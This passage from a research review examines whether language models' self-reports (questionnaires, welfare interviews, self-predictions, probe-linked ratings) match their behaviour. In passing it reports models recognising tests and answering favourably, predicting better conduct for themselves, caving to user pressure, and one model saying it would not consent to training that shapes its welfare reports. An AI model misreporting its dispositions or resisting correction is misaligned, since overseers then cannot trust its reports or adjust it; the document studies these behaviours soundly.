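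The shift could also have occurred because a longer prompt contains more items for the model to make its answers consistent with. Two further results support recognition as the explanation. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose scores shifted less, did so about half the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey, its scores shifted about as much with a single item as they did with five items when it wasn't told.

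They also rewrote all the items as reverse-keyed statements containing negations. This cut GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 points on the standard form to 0.38. With only forward-keyed items, the shift was 0.76. A growing tendency to agree can't explain all of this, because the standard form mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should then lie between the other two, but it was slightly larger than both. The negated wording probably weakened the effect, perhaps by making the items less familiar or harder to recognise as flattering.

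The single-item answers were mostly close to the midpoint, where a noncommittal model would also score, so the experiment doesn't show that they were more honest. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 was trying to impress anyone. People who fill in such forms tend to describe themselves favourably, and a model that recognises the form may reproduce the usual answers.

These models are now obsolete. Okada and colleagues tested newer ones, but told them to make a good impression. The October 2026 study *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* used a factorial survey instead. Respondents judge short descriptions of invented people whose characteristics vary at random, and a regression estimates the effect of each characteristic. This method reduces socially desirable answers in people because its purpose is less obvious than that of direct questions about prejudice.

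In one of the four surveys, respondents acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing, on a five-point scale. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. The six post-trained models rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher. On two other tests, which mention social groups less explicitly, the models still showed stereotypes. For example, when the text did not answer a question about two people, all 11 models leaned overall towards the stereotyped choice.

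The researchers suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger favourable judgments that models learned in post-training. If so, the indirect format would not disguise the question, because the word itself would prompt the desirable answer. This is reasonable, but their comparison with models that had no post-training gives it only mixed support. The penalty for trans women in Llama 70B (−0.18) became a small advantage after post-training (+0.05), as the hypothesis predicts. But Mistral 7B favoured them by 0.17 before post-training and 0.15 after, and Qwen 8B went from +0.06 to zero. The models are also several generations behind current ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare successive stages of one model's training.

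### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

A model might describe itself correctly just by describing assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a test that separates this from self-knowledge. They used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, tool misuse and lying under pressure. One measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects. The rate differs between exam subjects, so the researchers could correlate a model's predictions of its own rate in each subject with its actual rates.

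The study covered six small and medium-sized models and three much more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The three more capable models were tested both with and without reasoning. The models also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between the answers and the model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
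|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Self-reports based on a description alone were almost useless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did just as well when they were not asked about themselves. The high figure for other models is partly due to averaging, which removes noise from their predictions. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately, and these correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

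Models behaved nearly alike on the test of exam ability, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so it is unsurprising that self-reports failed to predict the differences between them. On two evaluations of customer-service agents, however, most of the reliable variation was specific to a model, and the self-reports still failed to predict it.

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On exam ability, where a high rate is favourable, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it needs confirmation, but social desirability would produce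 this pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey technique for sensitive topics in which respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them, not which ones. It did not produce accurate answers where direct questions had failed. The lack of deniability in direct questions therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, although they can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

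There is a little evidence that the models have knowledge beyond what they share. Predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with a model's own behaviour at 0.12 after the researchers controlled for the average behaviour of the other models. A model could produce this correlation by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself. More capable models did not give detectably better self-reports, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

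A personality questionnaire asks how calm a model is overall, while these correlations show whether a model can predict in which situations it is more or less likely to do something. A model could fail at such predictions and still report correctly that it is calmer than most. But the favourable shift is an error in the overall level, so the results give no reason to trust questionnaire scores either.

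### Training on first-person reactions

Training a model to talk about itself in a certain way may also change what it does. Wu and colleagues tested this using an idea from Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, explanations and willingness to try.

The researchers had GPT-4o generate about 340 short reactions to everyday situations for each of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They trained ten open-weight models on each set separately. The prompts in the training examples were all requests for immediate reactions, such as "What went through your mind?"

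The models then took a new inventory in which each item has six possible replies, one for each belief. On kinds of items the training had not covered, such as general statements about oneself and explanations of events, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

Standard questionnaires were less precise. In the two models that answered them with ratings, scores for self-esteem, loneliness, self-efficacy and neuroticism improved when the trained belief was positive and worsened when it was negative. But the score that changed the most was usually not the one that matched the belief. A researcher who saw only these scores could tell that something negative had happened to the model, but often not which belief it had learned.

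Behaviour outside the questionnaires changed too. The researchers used five sets of trained models and predicted in advance which beliefs would affect which tasks. Two predictions held in every set:

- Models trained as incapable put more probability on "I don't know" in a multiple-choice test. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, they did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as much as models trained as capable.
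- Models trained as worthless were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained as worthy.

Other measures did not follow the predictions. Models' stated confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, while their conformity to a user's wrong answer did not change. They continued to refuse nearly all harmful requests.

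The "I don't know" result is the more convincing of the two, since stating a need is close to describing oneself. But the researchers measured the probabilities of prepared answers, so it is still uncertain how much the models would change over a long task.

In another check on the inventory result, the researchers replaced each situation with "Say something" and subtracted the score that each reply received in this neutral context. In the one model they report, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the shift was therefore a preference for certain replies whatever the situation. That would be a response bias if the aim were to measure reactions to particular events, but someone convinced that she is incapable might also prefer the same replies in every situation.

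In the experiment, training on reactions alone both rewarded a self-description and changed a disposition, which makes the two harder to separate. A developer who teaches a model to describe itself as calm may also make it somewhat calmer. But the self-description can still be wrong. For the models trained as incapable, "I give up easily" had become more accurate, but "I don't know much" had not, since they answered about as many questions correctly as the capable versions when "I don't know" was not an option.

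### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers are better placed than outsiders to know where an answer came from. Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its Claude models and discusses this problem at some length. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, using 41 starting questions and about 25 interviews per question. Mythos 5.1 gave its situation an average rating of 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

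An automated judge rated the consistency of the answers across interviews at 7.53 out of 10 on average. Interviewers who pushed for positive answers got ratings only 0.69 points higher than those who pushed for negative ones. These are useful measures of stability, but the rehearsed model in the thought experiment would score just as well.

In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 said it might be answering positively only because Anthropic had trained it to. Anthropic suggests that the training data may contain discussions of how training could invalidate such reports, and doesn't attribute the responses to advanced self-awareness. When three instances of the model read a draft of the assessment, all of them objected to this passage. The model also said it would not consent to training that directly shapes its reports about its welfare.

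Anthropic is right that the model's warning that training may have shaped its answers is poor evidence of self-awareness, since a model could learn the warning from text. But if discussions in the training data can produce the warning, they can also produce the mildly positive ratings. The warning may also be correct even if the model only repeats it, because its truth depends on how the model was trained. Anthropic acknowledges that character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare may all affect the results, and that it can't yet separate their effects.

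The evidence about the models' expressions of uncertainty is more direct. The blog post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. For statements such as "I genuinely don't know what I am", these were often examples written to shape the model's character on the subject of uncertainty about consciousness. Anthropic called this unsurprising because it uses Claude's constitution, a document describing the model's intended character, at several stages of training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

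That is good evidence of where the hedging comes from. The hedging may still be right, and Anthropic is just as uncertain, but Claude's uncertainty isn't independent support for Anthropic's position.

Mowshowitz, an outside critic, argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if Anthropic had trained it on how to answer them, though he says the exact cause is unknown. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, he adds that Anthropic may mistake what a model says in an obvious welfare interview for its true view. The results of Salecha and colleagues make this a fair concern, and varying the interviewer's style doesn't remove it if the model can still tell the purpose from the questions.

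### When a learned answer is informative

Defenders of self-reports can argue that people learn their self-descriptions too. A woman whose parents called her shy may still call herself shy at forty, whether or not she is. Beck's patients sincerely describe themselves as incapable when they are capable. If learning an answer from others made it worthless, psychologists would have to discard most questionnaires given to people.

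A person's answer is usually better evidence than a model's because experience can correct it, not because of where it came from. Someone who thinks of herself as patient notices when she loses her temper, and her children may tell her if she doesn't. Blandfort and Pawar argue that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If so, a model's self-description can stay wrong indefinitely.

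Developers could add such a correction by training a model on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. The models got better at predicting the behaviours they were trained on, but the training also changed those behaviours, so the models partly described what they had been like before. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours. Repeated rounds of measurement and training might make the descriptions match the behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show that they would.

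Without such a correction, researchers need evidence about which kind of training produced the answer. For each kind, the table lists a result that would point to it.

| Source of the answer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Text about questionnaires | The answer changes when the items are unfamiliar or the model can't recognise a test |
| General knowledge of assistants | The model gives the same answer about other assistants, even where it behaves differently from them |
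| Rewarded self-description | The answer changes between two stages of training while the behaviour stays the same |
| Changed disposition | The answer follows the behaviour when the developer trains only the behaviour |

The last result would be the most valuable, because it would show that the answer depends on the disposition. Developers could test for this by training some versions of a model to be more patient and others to be less patient, using only examples of patient or impatient behaviour. If the more patient versions also rated themselves as more patient, and their ratings of other assistants rose by less, the self-rating would carry information about that particular model. The developers would have to give the questionnaire in a fresh context, since a model that can see its own patient replies could rate them as an outsider would.

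A developer could also keep a set of self-report questions, and anything resembling them, out of post-training. That would prevent post-training from teaching the answers directly, but questionnaires in the original training text could still influence them. So could other character training, since Wu and colleagues found that its effects can spread to answers that nobody trained.

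## Agreement with behaviour and with internal measurements

The rehearsed model and the tracking model in the thought experiment give identical answers, so no calculation on those answers can tell them apart. An outside criterion might, because it is measured separately from the answers. Suppose a researcher counts how often each of several models abandons a correct answer when a user objects to it. If the models whose answers describe them as firm do this less often, the self-descriptions carry information about behaviour. If the self-descriptions and the counts are unrelated, the self-descriptions may be uninformative, or the counts may be a poor measure of firmness.

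### What makes a criterion fair

A questionnaire should be checked against a measure that covers the same content. A trait such as conscientiousness is a tendency across many situations, so it predicts any single act poorly, even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, while people's stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. A general self-description could therefore be accurate and still predict little about how a model plays one card game.

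The researcher also needs to know how reliable the criterion is, because random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The highest correlation to expect is

r_max = √(r_xx · r_yy)

where r_xx is the reliability of the questionnaire and r_yy that of the criterion. If the questionnaire is almost perfectly reliable but the ratings of behaviour have a reliability of 0.31, the ceiling is about 0.56. An observed correlation of 0.40 is then 71% of what was possible, and dividing by the ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation without measurement error.

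Finally, the criterion should come from a different source, so that shared method variance can't account for the agreement.

### Twenty-five models and 151 human raters

Most comparisons of self-report with behaviour have used inventories written for people, so poor agreement could simply mean that human traits are the wrong ones for describing chatbots. To try to rule this out, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests and agreeing with a user's opinion. The model rates a statement from 1 to 5 in 240 of the items and chooses between four responses to a scenario in the other 60.

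Factor analysis of the 240 statements left 100 items on five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user, structuring answers, showing engagement)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (caution and refusal)
- boldness (originality and confident opinions)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers to continue)

Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for every factor, and the same factors appeared in both halves of the data, so the questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards.

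To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the 25 models 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 in total. He paid 151 people to rate 300 of these replies on all five factors, and had three language models rate all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column divides the correlation between self-report and human ratings by its ceiling.

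| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

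On average, self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and model judges agreed with each other at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that an outsider could see, but the self-reports mostly did not reflect those differences.

The failure of self-reports is clearest for guardedness, because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 2.0 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above. The top of the interval for guardedness is 0.16, or only about 0.21 after correction. The evidence on responsiveness and boldness is much weaker. Their intervals reach 0.46 and 0.47, or about 0.67 after correction, so those self-reports could still be moderately valid.

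Even the result for guardedness is open to doubt, because the human ratings were averaged over all 20 requests, 16 of which were meant to bring out something else. On the four requests that invited caution, self-reported guardedness correlated with human ratings at 0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.62). With only six to nine ratings per model, this could easily be chance, and the same kind of analysis produced a correlation of −0.42 for responsiveness from ratings whose reliability was about zero. But a larger set of requests that call for caution would be a fairer test, since self-reported caution is about how a model responds to such requests.

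Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and the corrected value of 0.71 depends on a rough estimate of reliability. When Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 and averaged 0.22, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12) but predicted offers to continue somewhat better (0.35). This is reasonable, since the items ask about unrequested additions, not length.

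Contreras also found that the self-reports disagreed with each other. Statements and scenarios written for the same characteristic ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so a model that rates itself as likely to add unrequested detail is no more likely to choose the detailed reply in a scenario. The questionnaire may therefore measure only how a model responds to statements on a five-point scale, rather than a general self-image that doesn't match its behaviour.

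### Model judges as a criterion

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often have language models rate the behaviour instead. Contreras used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no judge rated models from its own developer. On the 300 replies that people had also rated, the judges' average scores for each model correlated with people's at 0.78 for guardedness but only 0.38 for deference. The average correlation between pairs of judges was also low for deference, at 0.32.

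The judges can agree with people without using the same standard. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. A judge that mostly measures length will agree with people when wordy replies are also long, but will fail to mark a short reply as verbose when it consists of disclaimers.

Self-reports of Responsiveness correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. A researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the scale was reasonably valid. The judges' ratings and the self-reports may agree because both reflect a learned idea of a good assistant that people don't apply to the replies. Excluding judges from the same developer would not prevent this if developers train on similar material. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement, because the correlation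 rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them.

The statistical evidence for a shared source is weak. The difference between the correlation with the judges' scores (0.53) and the correlation with the human scores (0.18) is significant at p = 0.042, but this is a single test on one of five factors, with no correction for the other four. The human scores are also noisier, because people rated 300 replies and the judges rated 2,500. Noise alone would lower the correlation with the human scores, although after correction for noise it is still only 0.26, about half of 0.53.

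Another test is whether one underlying quality could have produced all three sets of scores. If self-reports, judges and people reflect that quality with strengths a, b and c, the correlation between self-reports and people is ac. The product of the other two correlations is ab × bc, or ac·b², which can't exceed ac because b is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so this test, unlike the previous one, doesn't reach significance, and one common quality remains possible. This test is also fairer, because noise in the human scores affects both sides of the comparison equally.

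An earlier version of the study scored some items in the wrong direction when calculating the factor scores. Correcting the error weakened the result for responsiveness and removed a positive correlation for guardedness.

The shared source is a hypothesis that fits one factor in one study, but it is still a good reason to check model judges against people before using them to validate self-reports, particularly for a broad quality such as helpfulness. Adding more model judges would not help, since they could all share the same standard.

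### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They compared the scores with behaviour in 16 of the models, leaving out Centaur because it did not follow the instructions for the behavioural tasks well enough. For sexism, they examined the wording of reference letters for men and women. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to users who differed only in race. For morality, they asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas and used GPT-4o to classify which values the advice supported.

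The questionnaires did fairly well on internal checks. Most models gave the same answers to reworded items about as often as a sample of 150 Americans did. They were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. Scores on different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people: sexism with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with the protective form of sexism at 0.43, and fairness with the hostile form at −0.37. With only 17 models, the confidence interval for the correlation between sexism and racism runs from about 0 to 0.78. All these scores come from self-reports on similar scales, so shared method variance may explain part of the pattern.

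The questionnaire scores did not match behaviour. Their correlations with the behavioural tasks were negative for sexism and racism, and weakly positive or negative for the other constructs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote letters praising women's warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but larger differences between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users.

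Whatever explains the mismatch, a company that relied on the questionnaires could therefore release a biased model with some confidence that it was fair. It is harder to say what the mismatch reveals about the self-reports, because the tasks match the questionnaires only loosely. Someone could sincerely reject the statement that women are too easily offended and still call a female student warm out of writing habit. Larger models may also know more about which neighbourhoods are Black or white, which would let them steer users by race more precisely without holding more racist opinions. Jung and colleagues suggest another explanation, that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger trained safeguards that an ordinary request for a letter does not.

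### Specific intentions and separate sessions

To match the content more closely, Kocielnik and colleagues adapted a questionnaire from the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people act on specific intentions, which come from their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Each item named the behaviour and the situation, for example how the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game. They compared this questionnaire with a Big Five inventory in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced.

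The models did four tasks. The first was a card game that measured how many cards they risked turning over. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. The last task was a written version of the implicit association test, which measures how readily someone pairs social groups with stereotypes.

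For each task, the items covered two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers combined the two policies with 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per model. They correlated the model's endorsement of a policy with how well its behaviour fitted that policy.

The task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation in one version and began in a fresh context in the other. The table gives the average correlations, using attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks. The last column compares a model's behaviour in the two versions.

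| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Behaviour in one version and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Without the implicit bias task, the same-session correlations averaged 0.40, which is within the range Kocielnik and colleagues cite for people. For sycophancy, however, the correlation disappeared once the questionnaire was no longer in the context. The models' self-reports stayed moderately similar (0.59), but their behaviour changed completely.

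The likely reason is that the questionnaire primed the models, changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. After items about using independent judgement, the models almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion. When the same task came without the questionnaire, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time. A series of statements about independent judgement can work much like an instruction, even though nobody had told the models to be consistent. A safety test that kept the questionnaire and the task in one conversation would make these models look more resistant to pressure than they are with users who never see the questionnaire.

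Honesty remained predictable across sessions mainly in a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. With all tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation (0.65 and 0.66). The card game gave weak results in both versions.

The most stable result was for implicit bias, where endorsing a policy correlated negatively with behaving in line with it. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it, but the scoring allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model endorses a policy of unbiased sorting at 5 and a policy of quick, intuitive sorting at 2, and produces the same stereotyped pairings every time. Those pairings fit the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so endorsement and fit correlate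 negatively even though the behaviour never changes. The behaviour was in fact almost perfectly stable (0.98), which supports this explanation. A researcher could predict the stereotyped pairings very well from an earlier run of the same task, without a questionnaire.

The comparison with the Big Five has a similar weakness. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy and the card game. But the inventory doesn't mention the two policies, so differences between them could not raise these correlations. That left the variation between settings of one model, such as a temperature of 0.2 or 0.9. A trait inventory is meant to distinguish between respondents, and there is little reason for a general trait to vary with such settings. Between models, higher neuroticism went with less risk-taking in the card game, as expected, but openness was related to implicit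 bias in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. With 11 models, neither result deserves much weight. The study supports specific items over general ones, but its design made it unlikely that the general ones would predict behaviour.

### Personality scores and generated text

The best-known positive case is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025), in which Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality inventories to 18 models and examined text the models generated. According to Contreras, changing a model's persona through the prompt produced the expected changes in the text it later wrote. Scores were more reliable and valid in larger models, over a range from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues count eight of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity.

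This evidence comes from generated text rather than another set of ratings on a numbered scale, so it meets a condition that most of the evidence for questionnaires fails. It also suggests that a developer who wants a sociable character for a game can use an inventory to help check that the prompt has produced one, and that the character's writing is likely to be sociable too.

As with the MMPI-2 personas, the result doesn't show that the default assistant can report its own traits accurately. The researchers varied their sample by adding persona descriptions to the prompt, and the same description can determine both the questionnaire answers and the generated text. Jung and colleagues add that the results may depend on the choice of personas.

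Agreement in writing style may also not extend to choices. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their four tasks under 30 personas. The personas made self-reports more stable between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't make behaviour predictable for any model whose self-reports had failed to predict it across sessions. The average correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A persona can thus change what a model writes about itself without changing how it plays the card game or responds to disagreement.

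### What a probe measures

Researchers have no agreed behaviour to count for a question such as "How happy are you right now?", so some take measurements inside the model instead. At each of its successive layers, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula used to estimate one property from those numbers.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For wellbeing, they had each model answer neutral questions once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and took the difference, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. This gives a direction v in the space of activations.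 The probe's score for a piece of text with activations h is

s = h · v

which is high when the activations point towards the happy answers.

One test of the probes was steering, which means adding v to a model's activations while it writes. This should make its text happier, for example. A judge model picked the text steered towards the intended pole in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept, with a median of 82%. A second test compared responses written under opposite instructions. Those written under an instruction to be happy, for example, should score higher than those written under an instruction to be sad. Across the four concepts, the scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

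A probe that passes these tests may still not measure wellbeing, which is the label the researcher chose for it. The probe is built from text that a model wrote while acting happy or sad, so it may measure the emotional tone of the writing rather than a state of the model. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this, and also cite work in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in the text. They reply that a self-report that doesn't even match the tone of the model's last message is a poor measure of its state. Their reply holds if the model's state should show in its tone, but if a polite assistant hides its state, the probe would be the faulty measure.

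### Before and after the rating question

Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After each reply, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate one of the four states from 0 to 9. They calculated the expected rating from the model's probabilities for the ten digits. They took two probe readings, one averaged over the reply before the question and one at the start of the answer.

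Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same concepts fell. Within turns, the probe reading taken before the question had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations, where it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance. The reading taken after the question had a significant positive association in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6%. Both averages leave out the combinations without such an association, so the typical figures are lower.

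The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the shift does not establish that the rating question changes the model's state and that the rating then reports the new state. Any such question may change the state, or a reading from a single token may depend mostly on what the model is about to write.

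The second possibility matters for the 13.6% because the probe reading after the question comes from the same computation that produces the digit. If the model is about to write 8 for happiness, its activations may already contain something like "a high rating for happiness", and the probe may pick this up. Martorell and Bianchi list this among their limitations. The higher figure would then show a shared-source effect inside the model, with the rating agreeing with the activations that prepare it.

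The steering results also show some causal connection. When the researchers steered a model along the probe direction during the rating question, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change between steering down and steering up was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. As a control, they steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions at the same strength. In four of the eight combinations tested, the probe direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones. So the models can use information along these directions when choosing a number, but that doesn't mean they normally use it to report how the conversation has affected them.

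The ratings were also unspecific. A wellbeing rating, for example, should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. But ratings were most strongly associated with their own probe in only nine of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give eight. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings matched their own probe slightly more than chance would predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this.

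Changing the subject of the question made little difference either. A model's rating of itself had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user, and 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of "the assistant". Much of the self-rating may reflect the general mood of the conversation.

Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but the link between their ratings and their state before the question did not improve. The trend comes from three Llama and four Gemma models, all small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems. The study also used only one wording per concept and compressed versions of the models. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compared numeric ratings of sentiment with emotion probes and reported at most moderate correlations, but the probes were read only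 after the question, so the comparison has the same problem as the 13.6% figure.

### Reading a weak correlation

A weak correlation is strong evidence against a self-report only if the study could have detected a stronger correlation. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.31, as they did for verbosity and deference, the expected correlation is 0.28. A study of 25 models would then get a significant result about one time in four. Contreras estimates that he would have needed about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40 with 80% power, and even 50 might not be enough because many models share a developer. A non-significant correlation for one factor therefore means little, and the average over all five factors is more informative.

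Testing more models would not fix a poor behavioural criterion. Agreement between people and model judges shows that a behavioural score measures something real, but that may not be what the items ask about, as with the reference letters. The best remedy is to write the items and the behavioural test together, and to check the test on enough requests of the relevant kind. This is easy for confidence ratings, because the researcher can check each answer against an answer key.

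A model may also have a disposition only within a particular context. Sycophancy is the clearest example, since the models' behaviour in one session had no relationship to their behaviour in another. In such cases, a model can describe its behaviour in one context accurately and the report will still fail to predict what it does in a different one. This remains a problem for the questionnaire, because someone who reads "resists social pressure" in a profile expects it to apply outside the session that produced it. Researchers can test for this with little effort by measuring the behaviour in two separate contexts before they give any questionnaire. If the two measurements disagree, they should report the behaviour separately for each context and not as a trait.

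If a model's behaviour is stable, outsiders agree about it and the questionnaire items describe it, but the self-reports still fail to match it, the best explanation is that the self-reports are uninformative. Guardedness in Contreras's study comes closest to this case, though few of the requests were relevant to it. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that self-reports are uninformative, since models' predictions were no better when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. There is no comparable case for feelings. Probes are the only outside measure of them so far, and nobody yet knows how well a probe score reflects a feeling, or whether these models have feelings.
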